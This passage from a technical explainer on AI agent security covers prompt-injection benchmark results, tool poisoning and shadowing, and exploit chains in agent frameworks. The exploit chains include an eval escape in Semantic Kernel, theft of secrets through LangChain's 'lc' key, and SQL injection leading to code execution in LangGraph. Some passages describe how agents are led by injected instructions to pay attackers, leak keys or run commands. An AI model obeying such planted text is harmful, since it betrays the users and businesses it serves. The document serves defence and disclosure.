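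The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 differ even more. Some come from the competition, and the last three come from another Gray Swan benchmark, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| What the testers counted | Result for Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| All attempts in the competition | 0.5% |
| Competition scenarios with at least one success | 35.1% |
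| Repeats of attacks that had beaten at least one model | 2.5% |
| One "very strong" attack | 4.7% |
| Up to ten such attacks | 33.6% |
| Up to 100 such attacks | 63% |

Someone could make the model look safe by quoting 0.5% or dangerous by quoting 63%. To interpret either number, a reader needs to know who wrote the attacks, whether anyone had removed the weak ones, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether an attack had to stay hidden to count as a success.

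The competition's overall success rate depends on whether it is calculated from all attempts or only from those submitted for judging. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and then decide whether to submit it. They submitted 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

Companies also differ in what they disclose. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 included injection scores but no breakdown by type of agent and no results for repeated attempts. Google's card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute success rates.

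### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

If attempts are independent and each has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails.

This formula can overestimate the risk from repeated attempts, as it does for Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. From that rate, the formula gives a 1 − 0.822^10, or 86%, chance of success within ten attempts and almost exactly 100% within 200. The measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, about what the formula predicts after eight.

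The reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 36% of the time in one scenario and never in another. The average success rate is 18%, but even a million attempts will succeed in only one of the two. Anthropic's later screen tests used 14 scenarios, and 11 out of 14 is 78.6%. If the Opus 4.6 test also used 14, the attack failed on all 200 attempts in three scenarios and succeeded at least once in the other 11.

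The results for Opus 5 fit this explanation. In the screen test, about 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in a single scenario. The formula predicts that 66% of scenarios would break within 200 attempts, but only 7% did. In the scenario that broke, about 7.5% of attempts worked, so an attacker would have a 79% chance of success within 20 attempts if they were independent.

The average may therefore overstate or understate the danger to a shop, depending on whether its agent resembles the scenarios where attacks mostly failed or the one where they succeeded. The shop can't tell which from the published figures. The formula also doesn't account for real attackers improving their wording between attempts. In the competition, successes against each model grew roughly in line with attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

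### A simulated shopping market

In Magentic Marketplace, a 2025 simulation from Microsoft, agents acting for customers looked for businesses, talked to the businesses' own agents and paid for orders. Some businesses tried to manipulate the customers' agents with methods ranging from false credentials to injected instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these methods. GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent every payment to the manipulative business when it used injected instructions.

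These models are now old, and the market was artificial. But the attacker is a seller, and the customer's agent can't shop without reading what sellers write. Most injection tests leave out this difficulty.

### Warnings in a LangChain agent's prompt

A developer who uses a framework can't retrain the model but can easily add a warning to the system prompt. Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, tested this in October. They built a LangGraph agent with a tool for reading web pages and a Mistral model running locally. They asked it to summarise a page that contained an invisible command to ignore its previous instructions and either change its behaviour, for example by imitating a duck, or take on a new role, such as a sports analyst.

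They tried the attacks without a safeguard and with four kinds of system prompt, running each combination 50 times.

| Addition to the system prompt | Behaviour attack succeeded | Role attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 98% |
| A list of things not to do | 100% | 94% |
| The same list, plus a step to take in response | 4% | 0% |
| A warning to expect attacks | 64% | 64% |
| A strict definition of the agent's role | 0% | 36% |

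Prohibitions made no clear difference unless the prompt also told the agent what to do in response. With only a general warning to expect attacks, which is probably what many developers would write first, the agent still obeyed injected instructions almost two-thirds of the time.

The low rates are limited evidence of safety. Zero successes in 50 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. Qiao and colleagues also used only one crude form of attack, with harmless goals, and didn't adapt it to each safeguard. A real attacker could, because the safeguard is itself only text, and the model's response depends on both it and the attacker's text. The results also reflect the Mistral model's behavior more than LangGraph's, since LangGraph passed the page to the model in every trial, as designed.

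## Unsafe tool definitions

A shop can't retrain its model, but it can rewrite its tools, which largely determine how much damage an injected instruction can do.

Researchers have studied tools much less than models. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. About two-thirds were mainly about attacks on the model's input, such as prompt injection, and only four were mainly about faults in how an agent acts, such as tool misuse and code injection.

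### A city name that ran as code

Microsoft researchers built an agent that finds hotels to demonstrate a flaw in Semantic Kernel, the company's open-source agent framework. The agent's search tool takes a city name. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls the tool with "Paris". The tool discards hotels in other cities and then compares embeddings to find the best matches.

The framework discarded the other hotels by generating a short Python function that compared each hotel's city with the city name, which it pasted into the code between quotation marks. It then ran the code with *eval*, which executes text as code. A name like "Paris" is harmless, but if the name contains a quotation mark, Python treats that mark as the end of the name and what follows as code. An attacker who can influence the model's choice of city can therefore run programs on the machine that hosts the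 agent. The researchers used this flaw, CVE-2026-26030, to open the calculator on that machine with a single prompt.

Declaring the argument's type wouldn't have prevented this, because the malicious value is a piece of text, just as "Paris" is.

Semantic Kernel's developers put three protections around *eval*. The framework accepted only a single short function of the expected kind, rejected code containing any name on a list of dangerous ones, and ran the rest without Python's built-in functions, such as those for opening files. The researchers got past all three with a valid short function that used no built-in functions and no names on the list. It started from an ordinary Python value and followed the links that Python keeps between values and their classes until it reached a class that could load other software.

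Adding those names would have stopped this attack but probably not others, because Python code can reach the same function in many ways. Microsoft also noticed that the check ignored another way of writing the same lookups, which the attack didn't have to use.

The fix, in version 1.39.4 of the Python package, relies mainly on an allowlist. A filter may contain comparisons, simple logic, arithmetic and fixed values. It may call only approved functions and use only one variable, the record it is checking. The developers kept a list of forbidden attributes as an extra layer of protection.

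A permitted list is safer than a forbidden list because a developer can list the few constructs a search filter needs, but nobody can list every dangerous use of Python. Omissions from a permitted list are also easier to notice because they break legitimate searches and someone complains, while an omission from a forbidden list may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it. For a search this simple, the tool could avoid the problem by comparing the two city names in ordinary code, without *eval*.

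The flaw affected only agents that used Semantic Kernel's in-memory store with its default search filter. Upgrading removes the flaw but doesn't show whether anyone exploited it earlier, so Microsoft advises operators to check the host's records for signs such as an agent process that suddenly started a command line.

### A function the model never needed

Semantic Kernel also lets an agent run Python in a sandbox, an isolated environment in Microsoft's cloud with its own files. Two helper functions on the host machine move files into and out of the sandbox. In the .NET version, a developer accidentally labeled the download helper as a tool, so the model could call it and specify where on the host to save the file. No code checked the location. This flaw is CVE-2026-25592.

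An attacker could exploit the download helper with two tool calls. The first would make the agent write a malicious script inside the sandbox, where it couldn't harm the host. The second would download the script to the host's Windows Startup folder, so that it ran when a user signed in. This didn't require breaking the sandbox, because the download helper could copy files out of it. The upload helper, in both the Python and .NET versions, accepted any path on the host, so an injected instruction could make the agent copy passwords or keys into the sandbox.

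The main fix, in version 1.71.0 of the .NET package, removed the label that exposed the download helper to the model. Developers can still call the helper from their own code, and it now checks that the file will go into a permitted folder.

The shop's developer could easily make the same mistake by exposing a whole set of payment functions when the agent needs only one. The model could then change the account that receives the shop's payments. To catch this, the developer can print the list of tools the model receives and remove any that no customer request requires.

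### Tools that run any code

Some tools are dangerous even when they work as intended. Early language models were poor at arithmetic, so LangChain offered LLMMathChain, which had the model write a Python program for a calculation and then ran it. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* explains that an attacker could ask the model to repeat code instead of solving a problem, and the chain would run that code.

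A user reported the problem publicly in January 2023. LangChain didn't fix it promptly, so NVIDIA requested a CVE at the end of March. *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and lists versions up to 0.0.131 as affected.

PALChain, another LangChain component, also turned mathematical questions into Python. It checked the code before running it, and could block import statements, which load other software, and calls to a list of four dangerous functions. In September 2023, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that the list omitted a built-in Python function that loads software without an import statement. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities Affecting LangChain Gen AI* (2024), an attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2023-44467, to get around the fix for an earlier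 one. LangChain responded by lengthening the list. Semantic Kernel's list later failed because it was also incomplete.

LangChain also moved the vulnerable chains out of its core library and put a warning on the page for its experimental package. Developers now have to install the code deliberately, but the move didn't make it safe.

Other frameworks had similar flaws. In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) introduced LLMSmith, a program that looks for paths from the functions developers normally call to functions that execute code. It found 20 flaws in 11 frameworks, 19 of which allowed remote code execution. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the 20. Liu and colleagues then tested 51 applications and successfully attacked 17. They had chosen applications that looked vulnerable, so the proportion of vulnerable applications in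 general can't be estimated from this result. More such flaws have been found since, and *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 in software built around language models.

The best fix is to replace the general tool with one that does only the required job. A calculator needs only numbers and arithmetic operators, which a small parser can handle without running Python. An agent that analyses data may need to run code, in which case a sandbox limits the damage. Liu and colleagues worried that conventional sandboxes were too bulky for lightweight applications and that strict limits would break useful features. Cloud sandboxes like the one Semantic Kernel uses ease the problem of bulk, but developers also have to restrict the tools that cross the sandbox's boundary, as the download helper shows.

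### Agents that write database queries

A free-form database tool is similarly general. The model turns a question into SQL, and the framework runs it. In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues built a job site with a chatbot that could read and change every table in its database. They made one version with LangChain and another with LlamaIndex, both running GPT-3.5.

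With LangChain's standard prompt, the chatbot ran whatever a user requested, including a command to delete the table of users. The researchers then added two rules to the prompt, one prohibiting changes to the database and another limiting each user to their own data. An attacker got around the first by asking the model to play a database assistant that could run any command, and around the second by claiming to be a different user. Both attacks worked in all 20 repetitions.

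In another test, the researchers hid instructions in a job advertisement, so the attacker didn't need to talk to the chatbot. When another user's question made the agent read the advertisement, the agent replaced a victim's email address with the attacker's and then answered the question as usual. The attacker could then reset the victim's password. The attack worked in all 20 runs on an agent that could make several queries per question. LangChain's simpler SQL chain allowed only one query per question, which prevented the attack.

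These rates show that a successful prompt keeps working on the same model, but they don't show how quickly an attacker would find one. GPT-4 was harder to fool than the other models tested, all of which are now old. But the attack is still possible in any application that runs whatever SQL the model writes. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) describes how plain-language requests can become harmful database commands.

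Pedro and colleagues also hired two security analysts to attack five real applications installed on the researchers' own machines. The analysts found a working attack on all five. In one, Dataherald, they could make the chatbot give false answers but couldn't change the data, because the application's code refused any command that would. Rules that the researchers had written in their own prompts failed to stop attacks.

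A conventional database can keep commands separate from data only if the developer writes the command, so letting the model write it removes that protection. Pedro and colleagues suggest checking each command and allowing only those that read data. They also suggest rewriting queries to reach only the current user's records. If the model writes a query for every email address, for example, the program first selects the user's own row and runs the query on that row.

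For the shop, *get_order* is safer than either, because the developer wrote the query and the model supplies only an order number. But the agent can't use it to answer questions nobody planned for, such as which month a customer spent most in. A shop that wants such answers needs the checks and a read-only database account.

### Descriptions that cause mistakes without an attacker

A model doesn't normally see a tool's code. *ToolTweak* (2025) notes that the model's choice of tool depends almost entirely on the tool's name, description and argument types. A vague description can therefore cause a wrong call even without an attack.

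Dehghantanha and Homayoun include ambiguous types among the faults that make tools behave in unintended ways. Suppose *issue_refund* takes a number called "amount" and the payment service reads it as pence. A model issuing a £25 refund may send 25, and the customer gets 25 pence. If the service reads the number as pounds and the model sends 2,500, the customer gets £2,500. Strict type checking accepts both values. Naming the argument "amount_in_pence" makes the mistake less likely, and comparing the amount with the order total would catch the larger error.

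Tools with overlapping purposes cause similar problems. If the shop has one tool for refunds and another for store credit, and describes both as ways to compensate an unhappy customer, the descriptions give the model no basis for choosing between them. Each description should state when to use the other tool.

Clear tool descriptions can't make up for a model that isn't capable enough. In the database study, two of the weaker models were unreliable as agents even without an attack. Their errors included calls to nonexistent tools and queries in the wrong field.

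### Descriptions written by an attacker

*MCPTox* (2025) credits the security company Invariant Labs with coining "tool poisoning" for attacks that hide instructions in the tool descriptions an outside MCP server supplies. The program gives the model these descriptions at the start of every conversation, whereas the model sees a planted review only if a search returns it.

CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a tool that adds two numbers. Its description includes an instruction for the agent to first read a private key from the user's computer and pass it in an extra argument. The tool returns the right sum, and its operator gets the key. A programmer who inspected the tool's code would find nothing wrong.

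A poisoned description can also affect how the agent uses a different tool. If the shop installed an outside tool for delivery quotes, that tool's description could include an instruction to copy a certain address on every email. The agent might then do so when using the shop's own *send_email* tool, even if it never called the delivery tool. CrowdStrike calls this tool shadowing.

The operator can also change a description after a user has approved it, as *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) warns. The shop can prevent this by storing a copy of the approved description and refusing any other until someone has reviewed it. But the tool's code runs on the operator's machine, so the operator can start copying the shop's data without changing the description. CrowdStrike recommends pinning tools to a fixed version, which helps only if the shop runs the tool itself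 or can trust the operator to keep running that version.

*MCPTox* reports that ordinary injections work much less often when an attacker just copies them into tool descriptions. Attacks written for descriptions do much better. *Subverting Tool Arguments* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that makes small changes to a harmless description. On one public benchmark, it succeeded in 95.32% of cases on average, where success meant that the agent chose the targeted tool and gave it the value the attacker wanted, such as the path of a secret file instead of the report the user had asked for.

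Limits on description length weaken cruder attacks but not this one. One older method succeeded up to 81.2% of the time, but its descriptions were typically 40 times as long as harmless ones, and its success rate fell to 31% under a length limit. This attack's descriptions averaged 70 tokens, well within OpenAI's limit of 1,024 characters. Filtering them with five detectors didn't lower the attack's success rate.

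A more reliable defence is to check the argument itself. If a file tool can open only files in the user's project folder, an attempt to read a secret key elsewhere will fail, whatever led the model to try it. With an outside tool, the shop's own program has to check the argument before sending the call, because the attacker may control the tool's code.

### Descriptions that win the model's choice

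An attacker can also publish a tool that does the same job as a legitimate one and word its description so that models are more likely to choose it. The tool can do the job correctly while also copying the user's data, and the agent receives only the result.

In *Spoofing the Toolbox* (October 2026), Dai, Sun and Tao measured how often agents choose a malicious tool when a legitimate equivalent is available. They had a language model rewrite the malicious tool's description repeatedly, using a practice agent's choices to guide the changes. Agents then chose the malicious tool 83.23% of the time on average. An earlier method, which reworded descriptions in the style of advertising, succeeded at most 51% of the time.

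According to *ToolFlood* (2026), an earlier attack of this kind could become less effective when the target model differed from the one used to develop the attack. GPT-5 still chose tools with the new malicious descriptions up to 92.13% of the time, although the researchers hadn't used it to develop them. Detectors flagged at most 4.25% of these descriptions, and people in a user study found them less suspicious than other malicious descriptions. Human approval is therefore a weak safeguard if the person sees only the description.

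Both sets of rates are for agents that already have access to the malicious tool, so they apply most directly to agents that pick tools from a large public catalogue. If a shop installs only one refund tool, which it wrote itself, its agent has no impostor to choose instead. Shops that install outside tools can't rely on a scanner to vet them. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes working examples of 12 kinds of malicious server and finds that existing scanners don't protect against them adequately.

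### Rewriting the refund tool

Suppose the shop's developer wrote the first version of *issue_refund* to cover any case that might arise:

```
issue_refund(order_filter: text, amount: number,
             card: text, reason: text)
```

The function pastes *order_filter* into a database query to find the order. It then sends the amount to the card and records the reason. This is flexible, but the model controls every part of the payment. A narrower version leaves it three choices:

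```
issue_refund(order_number: integer, item_number: integer,
             reason: "damaged" or "not_received")
```

The function now determines everything else. It takes the customer's identity from the login and the price and card from the order. For a damaged item, it requires that staff have marked the item as damaged after seeing a photograph, and for a missing item, it checks the courier's record.

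| Change | What it stops |
|---|---|
| An order number replaces the text filter, and the database treats it only as a value | Text that runs as a database command |
| The model no longer chooses the card | An injected instruction to pay the attacker |
| The model no longer chooses the amount | Inflated refunds, misplaced decimal points and confusion between pounds and pence |
| The code checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer | Refunds obtained by claiming to be someone else |
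| The code reads the damage mark or courier's record itself | A delivery note that imitates a "damage confirmed" field |
| The code refuses a second refund for the same item | Repeated requests, whether from an attacker or a faulty retry |

Most of the protection comes from removing arguments and from checks in the function's code, which work the same way whatever the model has read. The argument types add only a little. If a poisoned description or a malicious review takes over the model, the worst it can do with this tool is refund an eligible item to the customer who bought it, which could still be a nuisance, for example if the customer wanted a replacement.

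The narrower tool also slows refunds, because the customer with the cracked kettle now has to wait for a member of staff to look at a photograph. The shop could skip that check for cheap items and accept some fraud in return for faster service. The shop also has to restrict *send_email* separately, because the new refund tool doesn't stop the agent from leaking personal data.

### Finding these faults automatically

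A developer can look for some of these faults with a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Zhang, Nian and Zhao built one for agents in March 2026 (*AGENT AUDIT*). It recognises the labels that LangChain and other frameworks use to mark tools, and checks whether a tool's argument can reach a dangerous operation such as *eval* or a database command. It also searches for exposed passwords and risky MCP settings.

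The researchers tested it on 22 samples containing 42 known flaws, including LangChain's LLMMathChain flaw, and compared it with two general-purpose analysers.

| Analyser | Flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Audit | 40 of 42 | 6 |
| Bandit | 11 of 37 | 0 |
| Semgrep | 10 of 42 | 0 |

Bandit's published hits and misses add up to only 37, although the benchmark contains 42 flaws. Much of Agent Audit's lead comes from looking in more places. Semgrep found only one of the 22 flaws that involved exposed credentials or faulty MCP settings, but it found nine of the other 20. The same team wrote Agent Audit and the benchmark, so Agent Audit will probably find a smaller share of flaws in unfamiliar code.

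Agent Audit follows data only within a single function, so it can miss the connection when a tool passes its argument to a second function that evaluates it. Its confidence scores may also hide a real flaw. It gives a problem inside a tool a starting score of 0.90, then multiplies that by 0.20 if the code checks the argument's type. This lowers the score to 0.18, below the 0.30 at which it reports a finding. But checking that a city name is text would not stop the hotel attack.

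The analyser works mainly on Python, so it wouldn't have covered the .NET code in which Semantic Kernel exposed its download helper. Even in Python, deciding whether an agent needs a function requires knowing what the agent is for.

Agent Audit can connect to a running MCP server and check its tool definitions for commands that override instructions, suspicious web addresses and names that closely resemble those of other tools. It can also report when a server's tools have changed since an earlier scan. These checks should catch crude poisoning and later alterations, but they are less likely to catch descriptions that read like ordinary documentation, such as those in the two studies by Dai and colleagues.

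## Flaws in the frameworks' own code

The checks in the new *issue_refund* protect the shop only while an attacker has to go through that tool. The tool runs on the same server as a large amount of framework code, which the shop's developer didn't write and has probably never read. An attacker who uses a flaw in that code to steal the payment key can contact the payment service directly.

Most of the framework flaws researchers reported in 2025 and 2026 are old kinds of mistake. Some frameworks paste text into a command, as Semantic Kernel did in the hotel search. Others deserialize data without checking it, turning stored data back into live program objects even if an attacker wrote it. Agents make both mistakes more dangerous because a model can pass a stranger's text to parts of the program where the developer wouldn't expect it.

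### LangChain's reserved key

LangChain often has to save objects, such as messages or prompt templates, and restore them later. Its functions *dumps* and *dumpd* convert objects into a storable form, and *load* and *loads* convert them back. A saved object is a dictionary (a set of named values) that includes the key "lc". When *load* finds a dictionary with this key, it builds the object that the dictionary describes. It leaves other dictionaries as plain data.

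Data from a customer or a model could also include a dictionary with an "lc" key. *dumps* and *dumpd* should have escaped that dictionary so that *load* would treat it as ordinary data, but they didn't. An attacker who got such a dictionary into the data before LangChain saved it could therefore choose an object for LangChain to build when it loaded the data. Microsoft describes this flaw, CVE-2025-68664, as a failure to separate data from control signals.

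The security company Cyata (2025) found the flaw while studying the loading functions, where an attack would take effect. The mistake was a missing step in the saving functions rather than a faulty one, which may be why nobody had reported it in two and a half years.

The most useful object for an attacker was a "secret". A saved secret contains only the name of an environment variable, a setting that the operating system passes to a program. Servers often keep their passwords and keys in these variables. When LangChain loaded a secret, it replaced the name with the variable's value, and before the fix it did so by default. So an attacker's dictionary could name the variable that held the shop's payment key, and LangChain would fill in the key.

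### From a product review to a stolen key

The attacker doesn't have to send the dictionary to the shop directly. The most common route is the model's response, according to LangChain's advisory, which the open-source vulnerability database OSV reproduces in *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026). Besides text, a response has fields for extra data, and an injected instruction can influence what the model puts in them. If the shop uses one of LangChain's older functions to show customers the agent's progress, LangChain saves and reloads those fields in the background. An instruction in a product review could therefore cause LangChain to load an object that the attacker designed.

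If the application returns the loaded data to the conversation, the attacker may be able to read the key there. Cyata also found a method that works when the attacker can't see the agent's replies. LangChain's class for connecting to Amazon's models sends a web request as soon as a program creates an object of that class. The attacker's dictionary could set the request's address and put an environment variable in one of its headers, so that the request delivered the key to the attacker's server.

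This attack was limited because LangChain would build only objects from a list of approved packages, and most of those objects do nothing harmful when created. The advisory names three approved packages, none of them Amazon's, but Cyata reports that the default list also included Amazon's. Cyata also looked for a way to run code. Prompt templates in the Jinja2 format can run Python when a program fills them in, but Cyata found no way to trigger this just by loading a template. The application would have to use the malicious template afterwards.

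Cyata built a working exploit but withheld it to give companies time to update. It didn't report how often an attacker could get a model to produce the necessary dictionary, so the attack's success rate is unknown.

The advisory lists 12 affected uses of LangChain.

| What the application does | Affected component |
|---|---|
| Streams events in the older format | *astream_events* with version "v1" (version "v2" is safe) |
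| Streams a log of the agent's steps | *astream_log* |
| Saves untrusted data and loads it again | *dumps* or *dumpd*, then *load* or *loads* |
| Loads untrusted data directly | *load* or *loads* |
| Keeps a conversation's history | *RunnableWithMessageHistory* |
| Loads untrusted documents into a search index | *InMemoryVectorStore.load* |
| Reuses stored model responses | Caches in the langchain-community package |
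| Downloads shared components from LangChain Hub | *hub.pull* |
| Grades records of earlier runs | *StringRunEvaluatorChain* |
| Puts untrusted documents in a document store | *create_lc_store* or *create_kv_docstore* |
| Searches documents kept as raw bytes | *MultiVectorRetriever* |
| Imports chats from recorded runs | *LangSmithRunChatLoader* |

Only two of these involve a direct call to *load* or *loads*. A developer who searched the shop's code for those names could easily conclude that the flaw didn't affect it.

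### Safer defaults and a second flaw

LangChain released a fix in December 2025, less than three weeks after Cyata's report. The saving functions now escape dictionaries that contain the key. By default, the loading functions now build only objects on a restricted list, do not read environment variables and reject Jinja2 templates. Developers can override each of these defaults if they trust the data.

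Defaults of this kind can limit the damage if someone finds another way around the escaping. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) describes such a bypass and a related flaw, which LangChain disclosed in May 2026. Message history and the two older streaming functions were still loading data with the broadest list of permitted objects because their code explicitly overrode the new default.

The JavaScript version of LangChain had a flaw, CVE-2025-68665, similar to the one Cyata found, so a company that uses both versions has to update both.

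### A false checkpoint in LangGraph

LangGraph can keep its checkpoints in SQLite, a small database. In June 2026 the security company Check Point published *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), which describes an attack that combined two flaws in this code to run any command on the server. Porat had also reported the "lc" flaw to LangChain.

Suppose the shop runs its own LangGraph server and has a page for searching old conversations. The user picks a field, such as "user_id", and types a value. The shop's program passes both to the LangGraph function *get_state_history*. An attacker who can use this page, or send the same request directly, proceeds as follows.

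1. The attacker sends a field name that contains a quotation mark followed by database commands. LangGraph passes the value to the database separately, as data, but pastes the field name into the query itself. The quotation mark ends the name, and the rest becomes part of the query.
2. The added commands make the database return an extra row. It has the same columns as a real checkpoint, but the attacker supplied its contents in the request.
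3. LangGraph deserializes every checkpoint in the results, including the false one. Checkpoints use a binary format called MessagePack, which LangGraph had extended so that it could restore Python objects.
4. The extension reads the name of a Python module, the name of a function in it and an argument, and then calls the function. It didn't check which function this was, so the attacker could choose the one that runs operating system commands.

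The attacker does not need to change the database, because the false checkpoint exists only in the query results. The attack also does not involve the model, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not prevent it.

The attack works only on self-hosted servers that use the SQLite store and let users choose the field name in the filter. If the shop's program always searched by "user_id" and let the user supply only the value, the attack would fail. LangChain's managed service was safe because it uses PostgreSQL and customers can't replace the checkpoint store. Porat reports that LangGraph is downloaded more than 50 million times a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many applications meet these conditions.

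Porat reported the flaws in November 2025, and LangChain fixed the query flaw, CVE-2025-67644, on 10 December. That fix alone blocked the attack, six months before Check Point published it. LangChain then fixed the same kind of query flaw in the store for the Redis database, and in March 2026 it fixed the loading flaw, CVE-2026-28277.

Both kinds of mistake also turned up in related code. Tenable's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025) describes an earlier query flaw in the same SQLite package, and the Zero Day Initiative (2026), a programme that buys and discloses security flaws, reported unsafe loading in LangGraph's cache. Porat had examined how LangGraph loads JSON checkpoints and concluded that this didn't lead to code execution. Five days after Porat's article, OSV's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) recorded a flaw in that same code. According to the maintainers, it could allow code execution if an attacker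 could alter stored checkpoints.

### Prompt files and local services

Another LangChain flaw, CVE-2026-34070, let attackers read files. LangChain's old *load_prompt* functions build a prompt from a configuration, which can include the paths of other files to read. The functions didn't check whether those paths led outside the intended folder, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34070*, the US government's record of the flaw. If the shop let its suppliers submit prompt configurations, a supplier could name a file elsewhere on the server.

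The functions checked file extensions, so an attacker could read only .txt files through a template and .json or .yaml files through a list of examples, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34070* (2026). This could still expose sensitive data, because programs often keep their settings, and sometimes their passwords, in JSON or YAML files. The corrected functions reject unsafe paths by default, and LangChain is retiring them. A team that writes all its own prompt configurations was never at risk.

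A flaw in AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft tool for trying out agents on a developer's own computer, shows how an agent can undermine the common precaution of accepting connections only from the same computer. AutoGen Studio's service for starting MCP servers was meant to take this precaution, and it required no login. It also started any program named in a connection request, even one that was not an MCP server.

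Microsoft (2026) tested this with an agent that summarised web pages and ran on the same computer as the service. When the agent's browser opened a malicious page, a script in the page connected to the service and started the calculator. Opening the page was enough, even if the model followed no instruction in it. An agent that browses the web brings outside code onto the local machine, where that code can bypass a restriction to local connections.

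Microsoft fixed the flaw during development. The vulnerable service was never in a version on PyPI, where most people get Python packages, so the flaw affected only developers who had built the tool from its source code before the fix.

### Two flaws in LlamaIndex

LlamaIndex connects to many vector stores, the databases that hold embeddings and the passages they represent. Several of these connections built SQL queries from unchecked text. An attacker whose input reached one of them could read or change data, including other users' data, depending on how the application used the library (OSV's *CVE-2025-1793* (2025)). On the shop's server, the attacker might add a passage containing an injected instruction for the agent to retrieve later, without having to post a review.

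CVE-2025-3108 concerns LlamaIndex's JsonPickleSerializer class, which saves and restores objects. Loading a pickle, Python's own format, can run any code its author chose, while loading JSON can't. The class tried to load data as a pickle first and used JSON only if that failed. A developer who assumed from the name that the class loaded JSON might have used it on data from untrusted sources.

LlamaIndex responded by renaming the class to PickleSerializer and adding a warning to load only trusted data. Safety's *CVE-2025-3108* (2025) notes that the class still loads data as it did before. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1564* accordingly classifies the flaw as incomplete documentation, but also states that the flaw allows remote code execution.

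### What severity scores leave out

The bug-reporting platform huntr, which assigned CVE-2025-3108, gave it a CVSS score of 5.0 (medium), while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (high). CVELogic's *CVE-2025-3108* (2025) shows how each score was calculated.

| Part of the score | huntr | National Vulnerability Database |
|---|---|---|
| How easy the flaw is to exploit | 1.6 | 1.6 |
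| How much damage it could do | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| Total | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Both scorers assumed that an attack would come over a network, need no account, be difficult to carry out and require some action by another person. They differed only on the damage, which huntr rated low and the US database rated high. The higher score better fits the published description, which warns of "full system compromise". Both scores depend on the kind of application the scorer had in mind, and neither measures the effects of an actual attack.

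The scores for CVE-2025-1793 differ for a similar reason. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-1793* (2025) lists an original score of 9.8 and a later one of 9.1, and the only disagreement is whether an attacker could also make the service unavailable.

A shop's risk may be far from either number. CVE-2025-3108 poses no danger if the shop's code never uses JsonPickleSerializer. But if the code uses the class to load files that customers upload, any customer could run code on the server, and the score of 5.0 would greatly understate the risk.

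Scores also rate each flaw separately. The two flaws in Porat's attack scored 7.3 and 6.8, so a company that fixed only "critical" flaws, which start at 9.0, would have left both in place. The 6.8 is based on an attacker already having extensive privileges, but the query flaw made those unnecessary. The 7.3 is based on the attacker having local access to the machine, although in Porat's attack the malicious filter could arrive in a web request.

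A flaw can have a high risk score even when an attack is unlikely. CVELogic rates CVE-2025-3108 a "High Exploit Risk" at 73.4 out of 100, but the same page lists a score of 1.61% on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

### Who has to check the input

Some of these disagreements are about whether the framework or the application built on it should check the input. Maintainers often argue that a library can't know where its input comes from, while the developer who calls it can.

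LangGraph's maintainers made this argument about the query flaw in Porat's attack. In their advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025), they wrote that users who can choose the fields in a filter "likely already have legitimate access" to the checkpoint database, so the flaw may give them nothing new. They added that an application might still rely on the filter to keep customers' data separate. Porat's attack is a stronger objection, because being allowed to search a database is very different from being able to run commands on the server.

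The same release fixed how LangGraph handles the maximum number of results, which it had also pasted into a query. The maintainers didn't consider the old code a vulnerability, because a developer would have to accept unchecked text where the function calls for a whole number. Porat counters that Python doesn't enforce declared types when a program runs, so the text would get through.

The maintainers argued that to exploit the loading flaw, an attacker would first need to alter stored checkpoints, which would already be a serious incident. They knew of no practical way to exploit it in existing deployments, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026). Their argument was reasonable for servers that had installed the query fix, which had been available for three months by then. On a server without the fix, an attacker could supply a false checkpoint without altering any stored ones.

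Decisions on LlamaIndex bug reports can be uneven. In huntr's *run-llama / llama_index*, a list that runs to January 2026, the report behind CVE-2025-1793 earned $3,000 and the one behind CVE-2025-3108 earned $125. Many other reports of SQL injection or unsafe pickles were marked "informative" or "not applicable" and received no payment or CVE. One from December 2025 concerns field names in filters for a PostgreSQL vector store. Its title describes the same kind of mistake that had received a CVE in LangGraph less than three weeks earlier. The list gives only titles, however, and some of the rejected reports may have been wrong or described attacks that no real application would allow.

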